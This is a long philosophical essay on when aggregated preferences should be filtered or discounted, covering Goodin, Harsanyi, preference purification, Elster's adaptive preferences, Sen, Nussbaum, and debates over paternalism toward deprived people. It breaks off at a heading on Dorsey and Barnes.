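It is difficult to decide what rights should protect. Mill wanted to protect conduct that concerns only the person doing it, and his critic James Fitzjames Stephen objected that every action affects somebody else. Mill had in fact defined such conduct as whatever does not affect those interests of others that ought to count as rights. But a definition that already mentions rights cannot explain why people have them. Goodin finds a better basis for rights in respect for persons, since people who make plans need room to carry them out.

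Respect, however, also depends on attitudes and motives. Suppose a council adds up the pleasure residents would take in seeing a family driven out of town, finds that it exceeds the family's loss, and drops the plan only because a court forbids it. The family keeps its home, but for Goodin, the council insulted the family as soon as it counted pleasure in their humiliation as a benefit. He would keep rights as a backup, in case the filter misses something.

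This explains why he values his proposed rule against racist arguments in legislatures, even though it might not change a single vote. He grants that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction, but he thinks people confer dignity mainly through symbols and gestures. The argument is weaker when nobody sees the calculation, as with a figure buried in a cost-benefit model, because it is harder to say what the insult is.

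### Public debate and gentle paternalism

People do much of the laundering themselves. At a public meeting, it is awkward to argue for a road because it would suit one's own business, so speakers look for reasons others could accept. Goodin cites anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand. Villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and concern for the community mattered more as the discussion went on.

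He thinks voting has a similar effect. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people who cared only about their own gains would have little reason to turn out. He infers that those who do vote are mostly taking a moral stand. As evidence, he cites studies in which voters rewarded politicians for improvements in the national economy and not for improvements in their own finances. The researchers explained this differently, and selfish voters might also treat the national economy as better evidence of a government's competence than their own finances.

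Goodin's example of saving for the future is more persuasive. Individuals have a reason to discount distant benefits, because they may not live to enjoy them. Mid-century death rates implied a discount of about 0.4 per cent a year for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 per cent for an Indian of the same age. If those rates stayed constant, a benefit of $100 in fifty years would be worth about $82 today to the American and $35 to the Indian. A society can be expected to outlive its members, and some economists have wanted planners to override citizens' impatience. Goodin replies that planners seldom need to, because citizens vote for projects that will bring no benefits until long after their own deaths.

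But public debate is better at removing selfishness than hatred. Goodin concedes that "principled malevolence" would survive it. He also notes that because one vote has almost no effect, people may behave more fanatically in politics than in private life. Officials would have to exclude the remaining malice.

Goodin calls this paternalism but thinks two features make it gentle. On all but the last of his grounds, officials appeal to what people actually want, not to supposed interests they do not recognise. And officials only disregard a vote or a demand, without forcing anybody to do anything. He adds that where people will later be grateful, it is enough for voters to judge the officials afterwards.

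Whether disregarding a preference leads to anyone being forced depends on the policy that follows. If a legislature disregards drivers' dislike of seat belts, it may well pass a seat-belt law, which the police will then enforce against those drivers.

### Harsanyi's true preferences and Naboth's vineyard

Harsanyi's true preferences, the ones a person would have if calm, careful and fully informed, are also meant to correct people by their own standards. He thought it absurd that people should have the same duty to help satisfy others' utterly unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. Hedonists can call a want irrational if its object will not bring pleasure, but Harsanyi rejects hedonism in his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, so he needs another test. He argues that saying someone wants what is bad for him can only mean that the want conflicts with his own preferences at some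 deeper level.

This goes further than Goodin's gentle paternalism, since a true preference may be one the person has never formed because they never learned the facts that would have produced it. Harsanyi acknowledges that officials will often lack reliable information about manifest preferences, the ones people show in their behaviour, and even more often about true ones.

In *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) doubts that anyone could identify true preferences without using an outside standard. Somebody has to decide how much reflection is enough and which information is relevant. Peter can perhaps imagine being Paul, with Paul's tastes, as Harsanyi's method requires. But if Paul is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not, Peter must decide which Paul to imagine, and Heath thinks he can only do so using his own idea of what is reasonable.

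Heath also considers the correction a threat to liberty. In the Bible, King Ahab offers Naboth a better vineyard, or money, for the one Naboth owns, and Naboth refuses. Heath quotes the libertarian Robert Andelson, who wrote that accepting would have been rational but that "Naboth had a right to be irrational". Heath asks whether Harsanyi's officials would make such owners sell, and whether they would also force people to buy advantageous insurance or visit the dentist twice a year.

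Harsanyi's essay offers a partial reply. He held that free choice has a value of its own, V, separate from the value of its results. If one option would produce social utility W₁ and another a lower amount W₂, the second is still permissible as long as

W₂ + V ≥ W₁

Harsanyi introduced V to stop morality from dictating how people spend their spare time, but the same reasoning could restrain officials. If the exchange of vineyards would produce 10 and leaving Naboth alone would produce 8, a V of 3 protects his refusal but a V of 1 does not. Officials would also have to estimate V. Harsanyi also wanted stable rights that officials could not set aside for a small immediate gain, and these would probably protect Naboth better.

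Heath's objection about standards is harder to answer. Naboth refuses the offer because the land is his family's inheritance. An official who compared the vineyards by yield would think Naboth had made a mistake, even though he fully understood the offer.

### Whether there is a consistent chooser to recover

Much of the evidence on this question comes from behavioural economics, where studies show that people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. Many economists treat such choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake, a method known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that there may be no consistent preference to recover.

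In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked how much they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But the experiment doesn't show whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' too low.

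Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge", would judge such choices by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues test this standard with an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a copy of Joe who meets all these conditions. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much the fruit would benefit his health. If those facts don't determine how much pleasure is worth how much health, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he makes no reasoning error by taking it. In that case, an economist who says that Joe really prefers fruit has supplied that preference himself.

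The problem also affects Harsanyi's utilities, because he measures them by people's choices between gambles. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, adapted by the statistician Leonard Savage, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
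| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. No utility function fits both choices. If winning $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities of 0, a and b, the first choice requires 0.11a > 0.10b and the second requires 0.10b > 0.11a.

Savage himself was drawn to both choices at first. He then noticed that within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same, so only the first eleven should matter. He asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, decided he would not, and switched to gamble 3. Savage believed he had corrected an error. But switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2 would have made him just as consistent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Harsanyi's average cannot include a person with the original preferences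 until somebody decides which preference to change.

Infante and colleagues acknowledge that people make mistakes. They accept the electricity example because everyone can agree that paying less for the same product is better. They also allow that a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to resolve inconsistencies in the patient's answers to an earlier survey. They object only if the doctor claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

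The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised, replied that it does not require a perfectly rational chooser hidden inside Joe. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), describes Joe in two places. In front of the mirror, he regrets having eaten cake. In the cafeteria, he would regret having to eat fruit if he had brought too little money for cake. Asking Joe which situation shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on where he is.

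Hausman's reply works better when a person's regrets consistently favour one side. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to picture a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two conflicting systems inside him. Goodin's smoker is similar, if he still wants to be rid of the craving whenever he thinks about it.

Another reply is that purified preferences might be the consistent preferences a person ought to have, given their underlying desires, even if the person does not have them yet. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) considers this the more plausible version but argues that it still fails when people's desires are vague. She imagines someone comparing three flats by size, length of commute and closeness to nature.

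| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who simply counts advantages will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E, in a circle. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them consistent, but the person's desires may not determine which one to reverse. Thoma concludes that even if people ought to have consistent preferences, there may be no fact about which ones are theirs until they have settled on some. In the meantime, analysts tend to rely on their own values. For example, advocates of nudging often presume that people really prefer the healthier food.

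These objections most affect Goodin's seat-belt argument, because it depends on finding a consistent chooser inside the driver. The neighbours' truce and the argument from the purpose of aggregation do not depend on finding one in anybody. Gerald Dworkin may be right that the driver is inconsistent, but the driver could also become consistent by caring a little less about his long-term plans, so an official who always resolves the conflict in favour of health is using his own standard rather than the driver's.

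Thoma suggests two honest ways to proceed. Analysts can accept that some questions about what a person prefers have no answer, and rank options only where the person's choices, apart from clear mistakes, agree across situations. Or they can add a standard of their own, if they say so and remain under democratic control. In the driver's case, a legislature would either treat his preference as unsettled and look for other reasons, such as the cost of accidents to everyone else, or say openly that it values his safety more than he does.

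## What adaptive preferences are and why they are discounted

People can have consistent preferences that they hold only because better options were out of reach. Jon Elster's example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he points out that a utilitarian who takes preferences as given would see no loss of welfare in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he was convinced he would never get them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him.

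Elster calls this process adaptive preference formation and the preferences it produces adaptive preferences. They form because a person's options are limited, and they fit those limits. According to Elster, wanting a great many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and people have an unconscious drive to reduce this tension, which the psychologist Leon Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

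Many people simply like what they have, so a match between what people want and what they can get does not prove that their preferences have adapted. Elster therefore contrasts adaptation with five processes that have similar causes or effects.

### Five similar processes

Sen describes farm workers who are reluctant to move to the city for higher pay but may come to like it there. Returning to the country will restore their old preference if they have merely resigned themselves to the city, but not if they have learnt what city life offers. Elster thinks that preferences based on experience of both places deserve more weight than those based on experience of one. Preferences that change with every move give no reason to choose either place. But a lasting change in preference is only a rough sign of learning, because addiction can also change people permanently.

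Precommitment reverses the causal order of adaptive preferences, because the wish comes first and leads people to limit their options. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Others stay unmarried because they want to be sure their love does not depend on having no way out. Elster notes that precommitment and adaptation can merge, since a restriction people chose for good reasons may later be the only thing that sustains those reasons.

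Adaptation also differs from manipulation. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, and the political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is getting others to have the desires one wants them to have. Elster, who follows the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can do this on purpose. He thinks subjects come to admire their rulers mainly because constant frustration would be unbearable. An adaptive preference thus originates within the person, even if somebody else profits from it. A want that another agent deliberately installs, as in a designed mind, is not adaptive in Elster's sense.

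People can also change their own wants on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend, which Elster calls character planning. A man in a less than perfect marriage might unconsciously dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he might set out to appreciate his wife's good points. Only the second is character planning, because he acts on a wish to change what he wants. Adaptation is also less precise than character planning and tends to leave people wanting even less than they could get. But Elster concedes that, in general, we can tell the two apart only by knowing how the want actually came about.

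Finally, wishful thinking changes what people believe, while adaptation changes what they value. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, which is a belief about the facts, or that the top job is not worth having, which is an evaluation. The fox is therefore an awkward example of adaptation, because in the French version of the fable he wrongly calls the grapes too green, and whether grapes are green or sour is a question of fact. Harsanyi's correction for false beliefs would correct that fox's preference, but not the preference of a fox who knew that the grapes were sweet and had lost his taste for sweet things.

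How one reads evidence about discontent depends on whether the discontent comes from false hopes or changed wants. *The American Soldier*, a study of the US Army, found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton explained that frequent promotions had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead have stopped wanting promotion, while good prospects released others from this resignation. A utilitarian might dismiss frustration that rests on unrealistic hopes, but that reason does not apply to the frustration of people who have begun to want more.

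### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster approaches the practical problem of detecting adaptation through a puzzle about freedom. If freedom meant being able to do whatever one wants, a prisoner could become free by ceasing to want to leave. Isaiah Berlin objected that a government could then make people freer by conditioning them to want less. The puzzle still arises for economists who use people's preferences to rank how free they are. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, warns that such rankings may count adaptation as a gain in freedom.

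Elster answers that people are free when they are free to do everything they autonomously want to do. This requires a definition of an autonomous want, which he admits he doesn't have. He can list many processes that make a want non-autonomous, but he cannot say with confidence that a want untouched by all of them is autonomous.

He does have a test for adaptation alone. Suppose a woman wants to stay at home with her children and knows she is free to do so or not. A lack of alternatives cannot then have shaped what she wants, although advertising or family pressure might have. Frustration is weaker evidence against adaptation. Someone who wants many things she cannot have evidently does not adjust all her wants to fit her options, so her other wants are less suspect too.

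The test can clear a preference but cannot convict one. A monk in a locked monastery may want to stay for reasons that have nothing to do with the lock. For such cases, Elster tentatively adds a condition on how preferences may change when options do:

A person who strictly prefers x to y under one set of options should not strictly prefer y to x under another.

New limits may make people indifferent between things they used to rank, or make them rank things that used to seem equal, but should not reverse a preference. Elster imagines a free civilian who would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is inside the camp, he would rather be a guard than a civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. These reversals violate the condition. If he had only become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and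 still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-mastery.

The condition is too strict to use on its own. A farm worker who moves to the city and learns to prefer it has also reversed a strict preference, so an official would still have to find out whether moving back to the country would reverse it again.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but finds his explanation inadequate and offers another. On his account, an adaptive preference results from covert influence, so the person who has it necessarily does not know what explains it. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he saw that he despised them only because they hung too high. People who plan their own characters know what they are doing and why, so they can still have decided on their new wants for themselves. This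 distinguishes adaptation from character planning more sharply than Elster did. It leaves a hard case that worried the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which someone with terribly few options consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Her resignation is not covert, but few people would take it as proof that she has enough.

### The Industrial Revolution

Elster also discusses people who want something because they cannot have it, such as a person who prefers London when in Paris and Paris when in London. He considers these preferences easier to deal with, because people who get over them become both more autonomous and better satisfied. He borrows an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, given here in whole numbers. Someone has 4 apples and 12 pears and cares most about whichever fruit she has less of. She trades them for 6 apples and 4 pears, then for 2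 apples and 6 pears, then for 3 apples and 2 pears. Each trade gives her 50% more of the fruit that was scarcer, so each looks like an improvement, but she ends up with less of both. A very conservative person might make the opposite mistake. He would refuse to trade 3 apples and 2 pears for 2 apples and 6 pears, because he clings to whatever he has most of. Elster considers this attitude akin to adaptation.

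Getting over an adaptive preference can make a person more autonomous but less satisfied. Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that industrial life improved people's circumstances but created new wants faster than it could satisfy them. The totals below are invented to fit his assumptions.

| | Pre-industrial society | Industrial society | Industrial society with wider benefits |
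|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| By industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people have a total of 10 and see no better option. Afterwards they have a total of 6, would be miserable if they had to go back, and long for the society that would give them 9.

An ordinal utilitarian uses only the order of each person's preferences and cannot compare the two rows. People in each society would choose their own, so Elster concludes that an ordinal utilitarian has no grounds for recommending either. A cardinal utilitarian, who also uses the size of the numbers, can compare 10 with 6 and must recommend staying pre-industrial. Elster finds this unacceptable. He does not want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers, nor does he want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. In his view, a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh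 a small loss of satisfaction. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought the old way of life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings".

The cardinal utilitarian's one good reply is that industrial workers' unhappiness might be left out of the calculation if it rested on a mistake, namely expecting far more than they were likely to get. Elster doubts that this mistake explains all of their unhappiness, but he admits that the reply leaves a gap in his argument. He also does not say how much satisfaction a given amount of autonomy is worth. He accepts that pursuing ever more goods eventually turns into something like addiction, though he thinks early industrial society was far from that point.

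Elster does establish that a measure of satisfaction alone leaves out something important. Two people may be equally content, one because she has what she chose and the other because she has given up. He concludes that "ethics needs history", because nobody can tell the two apart without knowing how they came to want what they want.

### Sen's disciplined desires and Nussbaum's Jayamma

Elster's definition also covers trivial cases. A banker who loses interest in sailing because he cannot afford a yacht has an adaptive preference, but nobody thinks society owes him one. Writers on poverty and development are interested in people who have adapted to lacking something much more important.

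Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen agrees that the man's happiness is valuable but denies that it shows the man is doing well, because a standard of living cannot be so detached from the life a person leads.

A measure based on desires does no better. Sen had already discussed people who dare not desire freedom under an oppressive regime, and he extends the point to anyone whom society has treated badly. They may value something yet not desire it, only because they have no hope of getting it and fear disappointment. Fulfilling such "disciplined desires" is therefore no sign of great success. Even a perfect comparison of the strength of two people's desires would give a distorted picture of who is better off.

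Similar distortions seem to affect what people say about their health. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier people in India report more illness in surveys than poorer people do, although they have lower mortality and longer life expectancy. Adaptation is one possible explanation. Another is that wealthier people see doctors more often and so know of more of their illnesses.

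In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the best-known real case, that of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. The women there did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not complain or protest, because she saw this as how things were. She also did not think it wrong that her husband spent his earnings on himself and left her to support the children and do all the housework.

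These cases only partly fit Elster's account. If somebody spread propaganda to keep Sen's poor man content, Elster would call it manipulation. People who have lost hope but still value a better life have, unlike the fox, not changed their evaluations. Jayamma may have known why she did not spend her time wishing for better pay. If so, the influence on her was not covert in Colburn's sense.

The cases all involve deprivation. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns explains that Nussbaum has a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do and be. On Nussbaum's view, a preference is adaptive when injustice, oppression, ignorance or unreflective habit causes a person not to want something on the list. This combines a claim about causes with a claim that the person lacks something important. Elster needs only the causal claim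 to show that the fox's indifference is a bad reason for excluding him. Saying that Jayamma is owed something also requires a view about what matters in a human life, and fair pay is a much stronger candidate than a yacht.

How deep such contentment goes is an open question. According to *Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation*, the capability approach assumes that deprived people can fully internalise their situation, while self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, assumes that they cannot. If self-determination theory is right, patient questioning should often reveal that people like Jayamma want more than they first say.

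### Four conclusions

Writers who agree that a preference is adaptive may still disagree about what to do with it. They may give it less weight, replace it with what the person would want if her options were better, treat it as evidence of deprivation, or stop measuring welfare by preferences. A single decision can illustrate these proposals. Suppose a course that trains brick moulders, who earn more than carriers, has one free place. A carrier who has given up hope of promotion says the place is worth 1 to her. A better-off applicant says it is worth 4 to him. If we simply add up utilities, he gets the place.

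"Less weight" cannot mean a lower weight for the carrier herself. Halving it would reduce her 1 to 0.5 and leave her even further behind. What deserves less weight is her low figure, as a reason for passing her over. An official might rely half on that figure and half on the figure that women with a real chance of promotion typically give. If they say 8, the carrier's total becomes

½ × 1 + ½ × 8 = 4.5

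and she gets the place. Elster comes closest to this view, since he denies that satisfaction due to resignation should count for as much as the satisfaction of autonomous wants, although he proposes no formula.

An official who replaced her figure would write down 8. Harsanyi's true preferences suggest this approach, and theories that equate welfare with the satisfaction of informed preferences still have supporters, as *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) shows. Sen also mentions what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", though he does not make it the measure of welfare. But information may not change the carrier's answer, because she has watched the moulders at work for years and may already know everything about the job. The official would then have to imagine her with a different past, and would have many to choose from. Even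 where experience would help, Elster sees a drawback. He thinks people who grew up alternating between town and country would make a better-informed choice between them but would have less substance as persons.

The official could instead accept that the carrier means what she says, ask why she says it, and treat her answer as evidence about the kiln. Begon (2018) argues in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that a preference can be an unreliable guide to what justice requires without being irrational. A carrier who sees no point in training for a job that women never get is reasoning sensibly, but her answer still indicates that something is wrong.

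Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter describes a study of this kind by Tania Burchardt, who looked at sixteen-year-olds in a survey that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. Among those who were able to stay in full-time education, whether they did depended heavily on past deprivation and experience of inequality. Burchardt considers such a systematic pattern an injustice, whatever each teenager's reasons. The method suits groups better than individuals, since one teenager who leaves school may just dislike it. Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support in development research for the claim that poor people adapt. Where the evidence does show deprivation, the remedy can go well beyond one place on a course, and the kiln might have to open the moulding jobs to all its women.

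Sen and Nussbaum draw the most radical conclusion, that preferences are the wrong measure of how well someone is doing. Sen proposes looking instead at functionings, the living conditions a person achieves, such as being well nourished, and at capabilities, the person's abilities to achieve them. He doesn't think income is an adequate substitute. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor people eats more food but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Sen thinks it obvious that this person does not have the higher standard of living. On this approach, the official can ignore both the 1 and the 4 and ask what each applicant is able to do and be without the place. The carrier then has the stronger claim, having no other route out of the heaviest and worst-paid work.

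Capabilities raise problems of their own. Sen can rank two lives without further argument if one has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. But if the moulder's job pays more and takes the carrier away from her friends, somebody must decide how much the extra pay and the time with friends are worth. Adaptation can also still distort the assessment, as Robeyns points out. People with low aspirations may leave important things off a list they draw up democratically. They may also turn down opportunities they really have, and an observer would then mistake their resignation for free choice.

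All four proposals give the carrier a claim to more than she asks for, so discounting an adaptive preference has the opposite effect from discounting a malicious one. Leaving a sadist's pleasure in cruelty out of the sum reduces his claim on other people, which benefits his victims. When officials discount the carrier's resignation, she benefits, and the people who had been gaining from her low demands lose, such as the better-off applicant and perhaps the owner of the kiln.

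If Jayamma had actively wanted her husband to keep his earnings, an official who discounted that wish would have offered her something better by the official's standards but refused her request. Critics including Donald Bruckner, Rosa Terlazzo, Dale Dorsey and Elizabeth Barnes have questioned when outsiders may treat such wishes as defective. In *Adaptive preferences*, Khader proposes defining adaptive preferences by a lack of well-being instead of a lack of autonomy, partly because calling deprived people non-autonomous makes it easier to ignore what they say.

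## The charge that discounting adaptive preferences is paternalistic

Calling a preference adaptive means telling a poor or oppressed person, who has already had less than her share of most things, that her word about her own life counts for less than other people's. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, warns that a theory that wrongly discounts what someone wants may also discount her as a moral agent, able to judge for herself how to live.

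How serious the charge is depends on what someone does after discounting a preference. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a young woman in a very conservative society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She says she prefers it this way. An aid official who doubts that her preference settles the matter could respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to most severe.

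- **Disbelief.** The official does not take her contentment as proof that she has enough to eat.
- **New options.** A clinic offers her meals, which she may refuse.
- **Reduced weight.** When officials add up villagers' wishes about a new grain store, her wish that men should have first claim on the grain counts for half, or for nothing.
- **Coercion.** Officials make her eat, or prosecute her husband.

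Strict paternalism, which means overriding someone's wishes for her own good, begins only with the third response. But merely being disbelieved about one's own life can be insulting, so the milder responses need a defence too.

### Goodin on officials as judges

The strongest defence against this charge comes from Goodin, in a chapter on the liberal principle that each person is the best judge of his or her own interests. Some liberals support the principle by saying that people's mistakes about their interests hurt only themselves. Goodin answers that a driver who misjudges the distance while overtaking a tractor also hurts the people in the oncoming car. Others say that autonomy includes taking responsibility for one's own life. He replies that this might justify letting people judge their own interests but not making them do so. That leaves only the empirical claim that people usually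 judge their own interests better than anybody else would.

Goodin thinks this claim tends to fail in cases that involve adaptive preferences, probabilities or the distant future. Drivers tell themselves that they will never have an accident, but an official who plans for a million drivers knows that some of them will. Similarly, people who cannot bring themselves to pursue a goal may save face by deciding that it was never in their interest. Because the official has no personal stake, he escapes the pressures that mislead them, and Goodin concludes that he is probably the better judge. The remedy may be a public service or a law that compels people to act in their own interest.

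The argument shows that officials are free of one source of error, but they may have others. Suppose women in a district misjudge their own interests 30% of the time because they have adapted to scarcity. An official who has not adapted, but does not know which husbands are violent or how much a mother-in-law's goodwill is worth, might be wrong 40% of the time.

Officials also have their own reasons to misread people. A ministry that would have to pay for the clinic's meals saves money by believing the women are content, while an agency whose budget depends on how many women it has "empowered" gains by believing they are dissatisfied. An inspector who has approved Jayamma's brick kiln every year for twenty years has much the same motive as the fox, because it would be painful to conclude that the women there had deserved better.

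Goodin concedes that whether officials will judge better is a separate question, and that their failings may sometimes justify leaving a decision to the people. He relies on elections to keep officials honest. But with adaptive preferences, this safeguard depends on the same judgments the officials have discounted. Women who have stopped wanting more will not vote out a government that gives them nothing. Elections are a better check on officials who interfere too much, provided the people they interfere with have enough votes.

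He also admits that nobody can serve certain interests on another person's behalf. If someone makes up with an old friend only because her lawyer advised it, she has not really regained the friendship. Much of what a deprived person stands to gain, such as self-respect or the confidence to argue with her husband, seems to be of this kind. An official can make these things easier to gain but cannot give them to her.

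### Bruckner and reflective endorsement

Donald Bruckner denies that adaptation makes someone a bad judge, since it is often sensible to fit one's wants to one's options. In one of Enoch's examples, a teenager longs to compose great music, discovers that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy, which she eventually prefers. She would gain nothing by longing to compose all her life.

Bruckner therefore presumes that adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing unless the person does not endorse them on reflection. He also resists the view that someone who aims low to avoid frustration must be wasting her life. Under his test, as with Goodin's smoker, an official may discount only the preferences that the person herself rejects.

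The test needs an account of reflection, which Bruckner admits he has not fully supplied. People can think about inconsistent preferences and endorse them anyway. But requiring them to know everything relevant about every alternative would be far too demanding.

Enoch agrees that adapting can be sensible, though he thinks there is usually something irrational about it. If someone offers you a large sum to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. The teenager is in a similar position if she comes to rank philosophy above music only because wanting to compose makes her unhappy, since nothing she has learned suggests that composing is less worthwhile. Enoch does not think this irrationality makes the preference any less her own, so he would not discount it for that reason.

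Enoch disagrees with Bruckner about people who endorse their own oppression. The hungry woman may want to go hungry, be glad that she wants it, and have no conflicting desire. If endorsement is the test, her preference gets full weight. Enoch finds this hard to accept, because her wholehearted agreement may only show how deep the oppression goes. He directs the objection at theories that define autonomy as harmony among a person's desires, but it also applies to Bruckner's test. A defender of Bruckner can fairly answer that the alternative is for somebody else to decide which of her endorsements count.

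### Khader on bargains and trade-offs

Serene Khader looks first at what the preference is for. In her view, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it under bad conditions, and she would probably give it up under better ones. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal, and puts more effort into warning aid workers how easily they can mistake a reasonable preference for an adaptive one. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, describes three characteristic mistakes.

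Khader uses the phrase "psychologizing the structural" for a mistake aid workers make when they see a woman choose something bad and conclude that she wants it. She may be making the best of a bad situation, and her choice shows only how she ranks the options she has. According to *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives*, a study of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, some theories treat women who accept abuse as irrational or lacking in autonomy, while others hold that accepting it can be a sound response to the alternatives.

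Enoch illustrates the point with John Stuart Mill's discussion of Mormon polygamy. Mill condemned the practice but thought the state should not suppress it by force, since the women entered it voluntarily. He added that many women might prefer being one of several wives to not being a wife at all. A woman who chooses on those terms agrees to marry rather than stay single in that community, but her consent does not justify the community's failure to offer her monogamous marriage or its contempt for single women, because she has not agreed to those conditions. Still, an official who bans polygamous marriage and changes nothing else takes away her best option.

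The second mistake is to misidentify trade-offs that other people have imposed. Flourishing has several dimensions, and a person may have to give up some of one to keep another. If the hungry woman defied her husband, she might get more to eat but lose her safety or her place in the household. An official who looks only at her weight would conclude that she does not value her own welfare, although she may be protecting it as well as she can. The third mistake is to take an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a lack of it, as a visitor from a city might in a monastery.

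Khader's remedy is to deliberate with the people concerned. An aid worker would ask the woman what she would want if there were plenty of food and no risk in eating it, and they would work out together what to change. This takes much longer than applying a filter without consulting her, but it lets her explain any bargain the aid worker has missed.

### Terlazzo on authority over one's own good

Terlazzo admires much of Khader's account but thinks its appeal to flourishing undermines it. She develops the objection against Nussbaum, who ties adaptive preferences to her list of central capabilities. Terlazzo says a state shows people primary recognition respect when it lets them live by their own convictions, and secondary recognition respect when it also treats them as authorities on their own good.

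Nussbaum's theory provides the first kind of respect. She wants governments to guarantee opportunities that people may decline, so a believer may still fast. But she also writes that a habituated preference not to have one of the opportunities on her list "will not count in the social choice function", while an equally habituated preference to have it will. She therefore gives some preferences no weight but refuses to coerce the people who hold them. Terlazzo thinks this leaves out the second kind of respect.

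An individual may think a neighbour's values mistaken without wronging her, but Terlazzo holds states to a stricter standard because they owe all their citizens equal standing. The constitutional rule giving each American state two senators merely lets people who disagree live together, whereas an official doctrine about what makes a life truly human divides citizens into those who are right about their own good and those who are wrong. Terlazzo imagines a woman who, after careful thought, wants to have her genitals cut because she finds uncut genitals ugly. A state with such a doctrine, even if it did not stop her, would be telling her that her considered conviction could never be compatible with her flourishing.

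Also requiring a history of deprivation makes the problem worse. Suppose two women believe, after equally careful thought, that it is wrong for women to go to school. One grew up in a family that expected her to go, and the other never had the chance. Only the second woman's preference then counts as adaptive, and it stops counting as adaptive only if she comes to value schooling, which means giving up her belief. So she can never get the state to take her view seriously, even though the more fortunate woman can.

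Terlazzo suggests that adaptive preferences are alike in that people would be very unlikely to want them if they reflected in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would still help identify what commonly prevents people from working out what they want, such as hunger or illiteracy. But rejecting an item on the list would not in itself be treated as an error. If the second woman went to school, thought again and still disapproved, her view would count in full.

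This test is only a sketch, and until circumstances improve, officials would still have to guess what someone with a different past would want. It is therefore more convincing as a reason to build the school and ask her again.

### Dorsey and Barnes on the misuse of the label

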